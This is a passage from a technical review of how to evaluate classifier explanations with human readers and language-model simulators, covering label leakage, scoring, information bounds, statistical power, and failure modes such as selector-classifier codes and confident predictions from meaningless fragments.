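Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents the simulator from simply naming the right profession. The simulator then has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations, which rewards explanations that reveal those meanings. To demonstrate this problem, Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that consists only of the class name. It lets the simulator match "Class_0" to "surgeon" but contains nothing about why the classifier chose that label.

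With the class names visible, the dummy's score differed from the baseline without explanations by only 0.002. With the names hidden, it beat every real method, scoring on average 0.022 higher than the best of them and 0.138 higher than the baseline. Banning class names from explanations would not fully solve this, because synonyms can reveal the same information.

The researchers recommend using more texts that the classifier got wrong, choosing new or difficult tasks, and including a dummy explanation that leaks the label. They also recommend reporting results separately for each of several simulators, preferring more capable simulators, and repeating the test enough times to report effect sizes as well as significance.

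Most of this advice also applies to rationale-only tests, but the preference for capable simulators conflicts with Treviso and Martins's argument for a weak layperson. Both positions have some merit, because Llama-3.1-8B, the least capable of the four simulators, may have been unable to use the explanations, while a very capable simulator may need only a hint to guess the label. If the aim is to predict how people will do, the simulator should be about as good as people at guessing the label from random text. A simulator that gets 90% right from random text has little room to improve with a rationale, even if the rationale would help people a great deal.

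Poché and colleagues tested only small models, without step-by-step reasoning, and note that larger ones may behave differently. They also used no human readers, so their results show what can go wrong with simulators but not how much simulators differ from people.

### People and simulators compared

Hong and Roth gave their follow-up questions to volunteers and to two language models, a weaker and a stronger one, which gained far more from the explanations.

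| Who predicted the answers | Average gain from explanations |
|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 30 to 32 points |
| Stronger language model | 15 to 16 points |
| People | 2 points |

A researcher who used only the weaker model would have concluded that explanations help greatly. The comparison is inexact because people saw only a subset of the questions, all about GPT-4, while the language models' averages cover questions about three models. People also had to guess every time, whereas the language models first decided whether the answer could be inferred. Some of the language models' gain may come from declining less often once they had an explanation. This would explain why the weaker model got only 40.5% right without explanations on one type of yes/no question, well below the 50% expected from guessing. People got 76% on that type.

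The language model and people also differed on individual questions. Their yes or no answers matched about 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

A study of chest X-rays comes closer to a rationale-only test. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) trained a system to write explanations for a classifier's diagnoses. It then used CheXagent, a model for medical images and text, to judge from the image, the explanation or both whether a given diagnosis was present. The score is the share of CheXagent's answers that match the classifier's.

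| What the simulator received | Match with the classifier |
|---|---|
| Image only | 82.5% |
| Explanation only | 90.5% |
| Image and explanation | 88.8% |

The explanation alone gave the best result, and adding the image slightly lowered it, perhaps because the simulator sometimes disagreed with the classifier about the image. But the high score for explanations is easy to overrate, because the system writes an explanation only for a diagnosis that the classifier considered present or possible. A simulator that always answered "yes" might therefore do very well, and the test would need some absent diagnoses to rule this out. Explanations can also name the diagnosis outright, a form of label leakage discussed in the section on free-text explanations.

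Rio-Torto and colleagues also trained a version that produces explanations for patients instead of radiologists. In one example, "basilar opacity" became "widened areas". CheXagent's scores fell, which the researchers attributed to the unfamiliar wording. Patients might well have found these explanations easier to understand, but none took part. A simulator trained on radiology reports is unsuitable for testing explanations meant for the public.

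### When a simulator can stand in for people

Simulators are useful for tedious work whose results people will check later, but a claim that people can recover the label still has to be tested with people. A researcher can use a simulator to discard explanation methods that do no better than random text, to choose a few rationale lengths for the main test, or to find items that display badly. A simulator is also appropriate when the explanations will be read by a program, such as another model that takes them as input.

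Before a simulator is used for a larger part of the test, it needs to be compared with people on the same items. Both should receive identical rationales, gaps and instructions, including the random text and the human rationales. The simulator's results should show the same advantage over random text and the same ranking of methods as people's results, both where the classifier is wrong and where it is right. Using texts written after the simulator's training ended helps rule out that it remembers the reviews. Each new explanation method needs its own comparison, as the jointly trained explainer showed, and a simulator should never be used to evaluate a method that learned from it.

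People and a simulator can have similar average accuracy even if they make errors on different items. If each is right 80% of the time when choosing between two labels, and their errors are unrelated, they will still give the same answer on 68% of the items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Only agreement well above that level suggests that the same rationales are difficult for both.

People's answers to some of the items can also correct the simulator's score for the rest. Suppose people get 74% right on 200 items and the simulator gets 82% right on the same items, 8 points more. If the simulator gets 84% right on another 1,000 items, the estimate for people is 84 − 8 = 76%.

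This correction is useful only if the simulator and the humans agree often enough. If they agree on 86% of the shared items, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 2.8 points, compared with 3.1 for the 200 human answers alone. If they agree on only 60%, about the level that Hong and Roth found, the standard error rises to 4.6 points, and the researcher would do better to report the human answers alone.

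## Scoring the answers

The share of answers that match the target depends on the number of labels, how researchers combine several readers' answers, and how they count readers who won't choose. It is also an estimate from a limited number of texts and readers.

### Chance and the random-text baseline

With two equally common labels, guessing gives 50% accuracy. When one label is more common, chance accuracy depends on how people guess. On MultiRC, tossing a coin gives 50%, but always choosing the more common label gives 57%. It is safer to report the higher figure, because readers may notice the imbalance.

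It is best to report both raw scores along with the gain over the random-text baseline, because an 8-point gain from 84% halves the errors, while the same gain from 50% removes only 16% of them.

### Majority votes and single answers

The FRESH scores are based on the majority vote of three readers. Treviso and Martins averaged the answers of two annotators, so their human scores come in steps of 0.25 percentage points (one answer in 400).

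If three readers are each independently right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. By this formula, majority scores of 0.92 and 0.84 correspond to single-reader accuracies of about 0.83 and 0.75. In practice, readers tend to fail on the same items, which makes the gap between majority and single-reader accuracy smaller.

Agreement between readers limits how far a single reader's accuracy can fall below the majority's. Jain and colleagues report average agreement of just over 84% on Movies. If this is the agreement between pairs of readers, all three gave the same answer for about 76% of the items, and one of the three disagreed with the majority on each of the other 24%. A single reader's accuracy is therefore, on average, at most 8 points below the majority's. For FRESH, that means at least 0.84 if agreement was the same for every source.

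The average of single answers is the better main score when one person will read each explanation. A majority vote is appropriate when a panel will make the decision.

### Agreement between readers

Two readers who guess between two labels will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both readers chose at random, each using the labels as often as they actually did. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more readers per item.

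Kappa can be low even when readers almost always agree. If both readers answer "positive" 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. Reporting both raw agreement and kappa avoids misunderstandings.

Treviso and Martins also let annotators tick a box if they were unsure of the label they had chosen. These are some of the results:

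| Explainer and task | Match with model label | Unsure | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, film reviews | 89.25% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Attention, film reviews | 89.25% | 23% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Gradients, film reviews | 73.5% | 17% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Joint training, film reviews | 96.75% | 12% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Joint training, sentence pairs | 58% | 65% | 0.71 | 0.44 |

Annotators matched the classifier equally often whether the words came from erasure or attention, but they were unsure more than four times as often with attention. In the last row, the words mostly left them unsure of their answers rather than misleading them.

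Agreement alone does not measure quality. Jain and colleagues' readers agreed more often on MultiRC than on Movies (over 89%), but got fewer labels right. High agreement with low accuracy means the rationales mislead people in the same way, or the target labels are wrong. Low agreement on random text is expected, because readers with little evidence will guess differently.

### What "label information" means

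Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Before reading anything, a person who has to choose between two equally common labels faces one bit of uncertainty. Let $T$ be the target label and $R$ the rationale. The label information in the rationale is their mutual information,

$$I(R;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before reading the rationale, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader afterwards.

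Nobody can calculate this directly for ordinary text, because almost every rationale occurs only once. But readers' answers give a lower bound. If a reader's answer $A$ depends on nothing but the rationale and guesswork, it can't contain more information about the label than the rationale does:

$$I(A;T) \le I(R;T)$$

This is a case of the data processing inequality. It no longer holds if readers have another source of information, for instance if they recognise the review. In MultiRC, readers get some of their information from the question and the candidate answer.

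For two equally common labels, with readers making errors equally often on both, the bound is

$$I(A;T) = 1 - H(a), \qquad H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

where $a$ is human accuracy and $H(a)$ is called binary entropy. The FRESH study's results on Movies give these values, assuming the labels were balanced:

| Source of the rationale | Human accuracy | Label information, at least |
|---|---|---|
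| Human | 0.99 | 0.92 bits |
| FRESH, contiguous | 0.92 | 0.60 bits |
| Random, contiguous | 0.84 | 0.37 bits |
| Random, scattered | 0.65 | 0.07 bits |

An increase in accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92 adds 0.23 bits of information about the label, while an increase from 0.50 to 0.58 adds only 0.02. Near chance, each answer is so unreliable that a few more correct ones add little information.

If readers make more errors on one label than the other, $1 - H(a)$ is still a valid lower bound for balanced labels, but the full table of answers gives a tighter one. Suppose readers recognise every positive review and 70% of the negative ones. Their accuracy is 0.85, which gives a bound of 0.39 bits. The full table gives 0.49 bits, because a "negative" answer is always right.

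With $K$ labels, the bound becomes $H(T) - H(a) - (1-a)\log_2(K-1)$. For four equally common news topics, an accuracy of 0.85 therefore means that the rationale provides at least 1.15 of the two possible bits of information about the label.

Estimates of information from a full table are too high in small samples, because even guessing produces some pattern by chance. With four labels and 100 answers, guessing yields about 0.06 bits on average. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the target labels many times, calculating the information each time and subtracting the average from the original estimate.

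A low score doesn't prove that the rationale contains no label information, because the method may select words using a code that readers don't know, as the jointly trained explainer probably did. If a method selected a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one, the rationale would fully determine the label, but readers who didn't know the code would score 50%.

### Stated probabilities and usable information

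A reader who is certain and a reader who is barely leaning towards "positive" give the same answer. Asking for a probability preserves the difference. If reader $i$ gives the target label a probability of $q_i$, the estimated lower bound is

$$H(T) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 q_i$$

The sum is the log score, which rewards readers for giving the target label a high probability.

Suppose readers give 1,000 answers. They are 99% sure of 600 and get 594 of those right, and they are 65% sure of the other 400 and get 260 right. Their accuracy of 0.854 gives a bound of 0.40 bits. The log score gives 0.58 bits because it separates the rationales that settled the question from those that hardly helped.

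A reader who gives the target label a probability of zero makes the score infinitely bad, so the scale should run from 1% to 99%.

The log score is also the basis for a measure of information that takes the reader's abilities into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages. Encryption removes no information in the mathematical sense, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But people and ordinary programs can do nothing with the encrypted text. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted prediction methods:

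$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](T)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big]$$

The function $f$ assigns probabilities to the labels. The left-hand term is the lowest average log loss that any method in $\mathcal{V}$, the set of permitted methods, can achieve without input ($\varnothing$). The right-hand term is the lowest average log loss that any of these methods can achieve with the rationale. The difference is called V-information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, V-information equals mutual information.

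Recent work still uses this idea. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information", and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses that the result depends on the predictor as well as the data. *REV* adapts the idea to free-text explanations.

Processing a text can increase its V-information but never its mutual information with the label. This explains how readers can match a classifier more often from a rationale than from the whole review. The review completely determines the classifier's label, but people can't calculate that label in their heads. When the classifier makes a mistake, a rationale that contains only the words behind it may lead readers to the same wrong label.

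A human sufficiency test can estimate how much information its readers used. This isn't quite V-information, which assumes the best permitted prediction method, because people may misjudge their own certainty or fail to ignore a misleading rationale.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single items. The score of an item is

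$$\log_2 g'[r](t) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](t)$$

where $g'$ predicts from the rationale $r$, and $g$ predicts without any text. If a reader would say 50% without text and gives the right label 90% after reading, the item scores 0.85 bits. If the reader gives it 20%, the item scores −1.32 bits, because the rationale pointed the wrong way.

Ethayarajh and colleagues calculated such scores for language models on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences had the wrong reference label. Researchers looking for mistakes in the dataset can similarly start with the items where readers were confident and wrong.

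They also found that the log score can reveal problems before accuracy does. When they trained models for too long on sentence pairs, V-information fell to its lowest level while accuracy barely declined, because the models assigned lower probabilities to the correct labels but still predicted them.

Small samples are a problem here as well. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error, but for 100 answers with probabilities between 1% and 99%, the bound is more than three bits, while two balanced labels have only one bit of uncertainty. A bootstrap interval, described below, is therefore more useful.

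### L2X: choosing words by their information

Chen and colleagues used mutual information to choose the rationale in the first place. Their method, L2X, looks for the $k$ words $X_S$ that have the most mutual information with the model's label $Y$:

$$I(X_S;Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_m(Y \mid X_S)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The difficulty is $P_m(Y \mid X_S)$, the probability of each model label when only the selected words are known. Calculating it would require averaging over all the texts that could surround those words. L2X replaces it with the prediction $Q$ of a second network, which receives the selected words with everything else set to zero. For any $Q$,

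$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_m(Y \mid X_S)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(Y \mid X_S)\big]$$

The right-hand side plus the constant is called a variational bound. Like the readers' log score, it is a lower bound on the information. Chen and colleagues train both networks to raise this bound, so one learns to pick informative words and the other learns to predict the model's label from them. After training, L2X ranks the words of a review and keeps the top ten.

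For the human test, crowd workers judged the sentiment of 500 IMDB film reviews. Several workers judged each review. Chen and colleagues averaged their answers and compared the average with the model's label.

| What L2X selected | Model gives the same label as for the full review | Readers match the model label |
|---|---|---|
| Ten words | 90.8% | 84.4% |
| One sentence | 84.9% | 77.4% |

An average sentence in these reviews has about 22 words, so readers did worse with more text. But the rationales in the two rows also explain different classifiers, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice between words and sentences. The study also had no random-text baseline.

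Chen and colleagues write that 84.4% is higher than human accuracy on the original reviews, which they give as 83.3%, and take this as a sign that the ten words help people understand the model. The 83.3% comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, a study of small changes to a text that make a classifier change its answer. It is not comparable with the 84.4%, for several reasons:

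- Yang and colleagues scored readers against the reference label, not the model label.
- Their 200 reviews were ones on which the attack had succeeded, not a random sample.
- They took the majority vote of three workers and counted a review as wrong if there was no majority.

The journal version by Yang, Chen and colleagues also includes a test on a random sample of correctly classified reviews, with five workers per review. Human accuracy on the unchanged texts was 89.0%. The 83.3% is therefore not evidence that ten words are better than the full review. A fair comparison would have the same pool of readers label the same 500 reviews in full.

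### Readers who won't choose

Some reviews in the L2X study were labeled "neutral" because the ten words conveyed no sentiment or a mix of positive and negative. Chen and colleagues put these reviews in neither class when they computed accuracy, which could mean they dropped them or counted them as wrong.

In the comparison of AIM, LIME and L2X, this choice changed which of two methods scored higher. The same happens with these invented counts for two methods tested on 500 reviews each.

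| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / neutral | 400 / 50 / 50 | 380 / 20 / 100 |
| Accuracy, neutral dropped | 88.9% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy, neutral = wrong | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy, neutral = half right | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| Label information, at least | 0.45 bits | 0.57 bits |

B scores 6 points higher if the researchers drop neutral answers and 4 points lower if they count them as wrong. The last row treats "neutral" as a third possible answer, assuming it is equally common for both labels and so gives no information about which is correct. B scores higher in that row because its readers are seldom wrong when they choose a label.

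Researchers can solve this problem by choosing the main score before collecting answers and publishing all the counts. Better still, they can make readers choose a label and give them a separate box for "unsure", as Treviso and Martins did.

### How certain is the difference?

In the FRESH study, readers named 92 of 100 labels correctly from FRESH's film rationales and 84 from contiguous random text. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

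$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{100} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −0.01 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with no advantage and with one twice as large as the study found. On MultiRC, the four-point difference has an interval from −0.09 to 0.17.

The information estimates are just as uncertain. The 95% interval for an accuracy of 92 out of 100 runs from 0.85 to 0.96, or from 0.39 to 0.75 bits. (These figures use Wilson's method, which suits scores near 0 or 1. For the human rationales' 0.99, the simple formula would give an upper limit above 1.)

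Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if there really is one. If the true accuracies are 0.92 and 0.84, a study with 100 items per condition has a power of about 42%. To reach the usual 80%, it needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.92 \times 0.08 + 0.84 \times 0.16)}{(0.92 - 0.84)^2} \approx 255$$

items per condition. Confirming the four-point difference on MultiRC would take over 2,100.

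### Comparing the same items

These calculations don't account for the fact that all sources in the FRESH study explained the same 100 reviews. A review that is easy in one condition tends to be easy in the other, so comparing the answers review by review removes some of the noise.

McNemar's test compares two conditions using only the items where their results differ. FRESH led by eight reviews, but the published scores don't include the counts the test needs, which are how many reviews people labeled correctly in that condition only and how many they labeled correctly only in the other.

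| Right only with FRESH | Right only with random text | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.15 |

All four rows give scores of 92 and 84. The difference is significant at the 5% level only if readers of random text chose the right label for at most two of the reviews that readers of FRESH rationales got wrong. Publishing the answers for every item would show whether they did.

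### Several answers from the same reader

Three answers about the same review are not three independent pieces of evidence, and neither are 50 answers from the same person. A model with reader and item effects accounts for both:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c + u_r + v_i$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a rationale and 0 for random text, $u_r$ is the skill of reader $r$, $v_i$ is how easy item $i$ is, and $\beta_1$ is the effect of the rationale. Without reader and item effects, going from 0.84 to 0.92 corresponds to a $\beta_1$ of 0.78. If a method may help some readers or items more than others, the model should also let $\beta_1$ vary between them, or the interval for $\beta_1$ will be too narrow.

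The bootstrap is an alternative that needs fewer assumptions. A program draws readers at random from the study, allowing repeats, does the same with items, and recalculates the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* used this method for its simulation tests with 32 students. The intervals for film reviews ranged from ±9 to ±13 points, even though each explanation method had 181 to 320 answers. The explanation method with the most answers had the second-widest interval, so more answers don't guarantee a more precise result.

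That study also shows the risk of making many comparisons. Across five methods and two kinds of data, only one effect was significant, an 11-point gain from LIME on tables of personal data (p = 0.014). Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result even if no method works. A strict correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, raises this one to 0.14. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing one main comparison in advance.

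### Are confident readers right?

Average confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, as the FRESH study's ratings on MultiRC showed. The average also doesn't show whether readers are more confident about the items they get right.

Readers are well calibrated if they are right on 80% of the answers they are 80% sure of. Checking this requires sorting the answers by confidence, as in this invented example with 1,000 answers on balanced labels:

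| Average stated probability | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 58% |
| 80% | 300 | 74% |
| 96% | 500 | 86% |

These readers are overconfident, especially when they feel nearly certain. Their log score gives only 0.20 bits, less than the 0.22 bits from their accuracy of 76.8% alone. Replacing each stated probability with the share of answers that were right at that level raises the estimate to 0.26 bits. Researchers should learn the corrected probabilities from one half of the items and apply them to the other half, since using the same answers for both steps inflates the estimate.

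The same procedure can turn a rating such as "very confident" into a probability.

Combining confidence and accuracy in a single score is less useful than reporting them separately. With the full and half points used in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, an average of 0.5 can mean that every reader was right but unsure, or that every reader was confident and a quarter were wrong. If researchers paid readers by this score, a reader with a better than even chance of being right would earn the most on average by always claiming confidence.

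### A reporting template

The entries below are invented, for a test with two labels and three readers per item and condition.

| Entry | Rationale | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Model label | Model label |
| Items (positive / negative) | 300 (150 / 150) | Same 300 |
| Chance level | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy, single answers | 86% | 77% |
| … on the classifier's 270 correct predictions | 88% | 81% |
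| … on its 30 errors | 68% | 41% |
| Accuracy, majority of three | 90% | 81% |
| Marked unsure (readers had to choose a label) | 12% | 21% |
| Agreement between pairs of readers (Fleiss' kappa) | 84% (0.68) | 72% (0.44) |
| Label information from single answers, at least | 0.42 bits | 0.22 bits |
| Main comparison, planned in advance | +9 points | |
| 95% interval, bootstrap over readers and items | +4 to +14 points | |
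| Excluded readers, with the rule for excluding them | 3 of 63 failed two attention checks | Same readers |
| Published data | Every answer, with reader, item and condition | Same |

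## When the score misleads about the model

A perfect score against the model's label wouldn't show that the model used the words in the rationale, because people may name that label from words that played little part in the prediction. A model may also keep its prediction when given only text that means nothing to people. Each mismatch has several causes, and researchers can check for most of them.

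### Codes between selector and classifier

Lei and colleagues' training objective rewards accurate predictions from few, mostly adjacent words, whether or not those words have anything to do with the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a solution that satisfies this objective but explains nothing. The selector predicts the label from the full review, then picks the first word if the label is negative and the last word if it is positive. The classifier only has to learn which position goes with which label. Picking a comma for negative reviews and a full stop for positive ones would work equally well. Machine sufficiency would be almost perfect, but a person shown only a comma would have to guess the label.

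Yu and colleagues call this degeneration, and they found a milder case in Lei and colleagues' design. They trained it on comments about the appearance of beers, with a strict limit on rationale length. It tended to select colours, such as "dark-brown/black color" from a positive review that also praised the beer's "thick lacing". Most of these comments begin with the colour, so the model may have learned to use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. Colour could also be a genuine but weak clue to how people rate a beer. Accuracy was 76.4% from the rationales, compared with 82.3% from the full text.

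Their remedy is a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. The selector's training cost then includes a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \max(0,\; L_p - L_c + h)$$

Here $L_p$ is the classifier's loss on the selected words, $L_c$ is the third network's loss on the remaining words, and $h$ is the required gap between them. Suppose $h$ is 0.5 and the selector uses the comma code. Both losses might be 0.1, because the remaining words still contain all the evidence. The penalty is then 0.5. If the selector selects the real evidence instead, $L_c$ might rise to 0.7, and the penalty is zero.

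The next table has results for beer appearance, with about eight selected words per review. Accuracy from the full text was 87.1%.

| How the words are selected | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same, with the third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector that first predicts the label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
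| The same, with the third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The fourth row is the best evidence of a code. The classifier was almost as accurate with eight words as with the full review, yet removing those words did less damage than removing random words. The selected words must have contained little ordinary evidence, so the classifier probably relied on the pattern of selection. Adding the third network lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and made the remaining words much less informative.

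Yu and colleagues also ran a human test, but they showed two evaluators the reviews with the rationale blocked out, rather than the rationale alone. The evaluators guessed the sentiment and then said whether they had enough clues. They guessed 63.5% correctly when Lei and colleagues' rationales were removed and 58.0% when those from the last row were removed. A lower score is better here, so the result supports the claim that the new method leaves less evidence behind. It doesn't show whether people can understand the selected words, and the evaluators never saw reviews from the fourth row. Treviso and Martins's jointly trained explainer provides more direct evidence, because its words for sentence pairs were far more useful to the program than to people.

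Researchers can look for a code by training a small classifier on the mask alone, without the words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, did this for several extraction methods. Classifiers given the masks from Lei and colleagues' design predicted the model's label for 69.1% of IMDB film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and for 41.4% of news items on four topics, where guessing gives 25%. With FRESH's masks, the figures were 54.2% and 35.4%. In a second check, the classifiers used only the rationale's length and its counts of capital letters and punctuation marks. They predicted 57.8% of labels from Lei and colleagues' film rationales, compared with 51.2% from the same measures of the full reviews.

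These results don't prove that the classifiers used a code, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. Positive and negative reviewers may simply put their verdicts in different places. FRESH's lower figures on these two datasets make sense because its selector and final classifier never train together. On medical trial reports, however, its masks were more revealing than those of Lei and colleagues' design. The check is easy enough to run before any human test, and it is especially useful if the interface prints one dot per hidden word, because readers then see the mask too.

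### Confident predictions from meaningless fragments

Classifiers trained on full texts, without any selector, can also keep their predictions when people can no longer make sense of the input. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to a model's confidence, stopping just before the prediction changed. In one example, they reduced a question about a paragraph on Nikola Tesla from "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

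They did this for three tasks, shortening only the question or the second sentence of a pair and leaving the paragraph, image or first sentence complete. Crowd workers then answered either the original or the reduced version of 200 examples per task. The models were right on all of them in both versions, because the researchers chose examples the models had answered correctly and the reduction didn't change any predictions.

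| Task | People, original | People, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph (score for overlap with the right answer) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Sentence pairs, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Sentence pairs, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Sentence pairs, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Questions about an image | 76.1% | 40.6% |

When workers compared the reduced texts with the same number of random words, they preferred each about half the time, except on image questions, where they chose the reduced text 62% of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label. This conclusion is slightly too strong for the sentence pairs, where people averaged 47% across the three labels, compared with 33% for guessing.

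The likely cause is overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the right label a high probability, but it doesn't include fragments for which the model should be unsure. For example, one paragraph describes where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" "Broncos" was the first word removed. Without it, people can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9.

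Feng and colleagues then reduced the problem, but did not eliminate it, by training the models further to spread their probabilities evenly on reduced examples. Accuracy on normal examples barely changed. When questions about paragraphs were cut as short as possible without changing the prediction, their average length rose from 2.3 words before this training to 5.0 after it. For the sentences from pairs, the average rose only from 1.5 to 2.2 words.

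Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took small photos of ten kinds of objects and animals and removed the least important pixels one at a time until 5% remained. Three networks still classified 92.5% to 94.8% of the photos correctly, about as many as with all the pixels. With a random 5% of the pixels, the networks did no better than chance.

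Four people also classified 100 of the photos, all of which the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. They got 19.2% right when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when shown 30% and 68.2% when shown 50%. Guessing would give 10%, and people recognise about 94% of complete photos.

Carter and colleagues also tested the pixels selected by one network on other networks. The network that selected them was right 94.8% of the time, but a second copy, trained from a different random start, was right only 25.8% of the time. Testing a rationale on a separately trained model is therefore also useful. If that model fails, the rationale may be sufficient only for the classifier it came from.

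### Selection can convey the label

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on photos with only the selected 5% of pixels. These networks were about as accurate as networks trained on complete photos, so the researchers concluded that the pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. Their detailed results suggest that much of the information lay in which pixels were selected.

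| Network | Trained and tested on complete photos | Trained and tested on the 5% selected by ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% |

When ResNet18 selected the pixels, ResNet20 and VGG16 did better with a twentieth of the photo's pixels than with the whole photo, and about as well as ResNet18. When ResNet20 or VGG16 selected the pixels, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 92.5%. In each case, accuracy was close to that of the network that selected the pixels. That network had processed the whole photo and kept the pixels that best supported its own label, so the new networks could learn to recognise its label from those pixels.

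The same can happen with text and human readers. Suppose 100 film reviews all contain the phrases "superb acting" and "dull plot", and a classifier labels 50 positive and 50 negative from the studio's name alone. An extraction method with access to these labels gives "superb acting" as the rationale for each positive label and "dull plot" for each negative one. Readers who see only the rationales predict all 100 labels correctly, although neither phrase affected the classifier. Because every review contains both phrases, the one bit of information that readers get about each label comes entirely from which phrase the method selected.

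A random-text baseline doesn't reveal this problem. Random phrases from these reviews would lead readers to the model's label half the time, so the method would appear to have a 50-point advantage. Two other checks do reveal it:

- Ask the method for a rationale that supports the other label. If people are then just as likely to choose that label, the method can find support for either one. Chang and colleagues misled many readers in this way.
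- Delete or change the rationale in the full text and run the classifier again. Without "superb acting", the label would stay the same. With another studio's name, it might change.

Human annotators can give away the label too. In the Wikipedia comment dataset that Carton and colleagues used, annotators had to mark every personal attack. Comments without an attack mostly had no marked words, so a reader can infer from an empty rationale that the label is "no attack".

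### What people assume about highlighted text

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people infer more about a model from its rationale than the model's design justifies. In their invented example, a review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", and a system has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. People rarely give a country's name as their reason, so a selector trained to imitate human rationales avoids it. The selector predicts a negative label because of "Iran" but selects "disappointed", and the second network then predicts "negative" from that word.

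Readers will also answer "negative", so human and machine sufficiency are both high. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label to positive, but they will probably conclude that the system made an innocent mistake by giving too much weight to "disappointed".

To explain why people get this wrong, Jacovi and Goldberg use research on how people explain behaviour to one another. An explanation of an action describes what caused it and what the person intended. People also attribute intentions to machines, and a highlighted passage suggests two:

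- The passage is a summary. The system selected it before deciding on a label, and it contains everything the decision was based on.
- The passage is evidence. The system had already decided on a label and selected the passage to support it.

When a system selects a passage and then classifies it, the passage isn't guaranteed to be a neutral summary, because the selector may already have settled the label, as in the Iran example. The passage also isn't evidence for an earlier decision, because officially the system predicts the label last. This argument shows how people could be misled, but Jacovi and Goldberg didn't survey readers to find out how often they make these assumptions.

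Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps. The classifier first labels the whole text, a selector then chooses some words, and the system checks that the same classifier gives the same label from those words alone. People can then treat the rationale as evidence for the decision, though not necessarily all the evidence. But this is a machine sufficiency check, so the one-word question "did" would pass it. They recognise that many selections can pass, and they look for words that explain why the model chose its label over a particular alternative.

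### Readers who fill the gaps

People can also name the right label because they know things the rationale leaves out. In a fact-checking example from Carton and colleagues, the classifier has to predict whether an encyclopedia passage supports the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The human rationale leaves out the album's title. A reader who sees a 1997 release date next to the claim will probably assume it refers to the album and answer "supports". The classifier didn't make this connection, and the rationale's machine sufficiency was 0.005 out of 1.

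Readers can even do better than a model that has the full text. Jain and colleagues' readers did so with human rationales on MultiRC, so they must have used knowledge or reading skills that the model lacked. Scoring readers separately on the items the model got wrong helps detect this, because readers who mostly give the reference label on those items are solving the task themselves rather than predicting the model's label.

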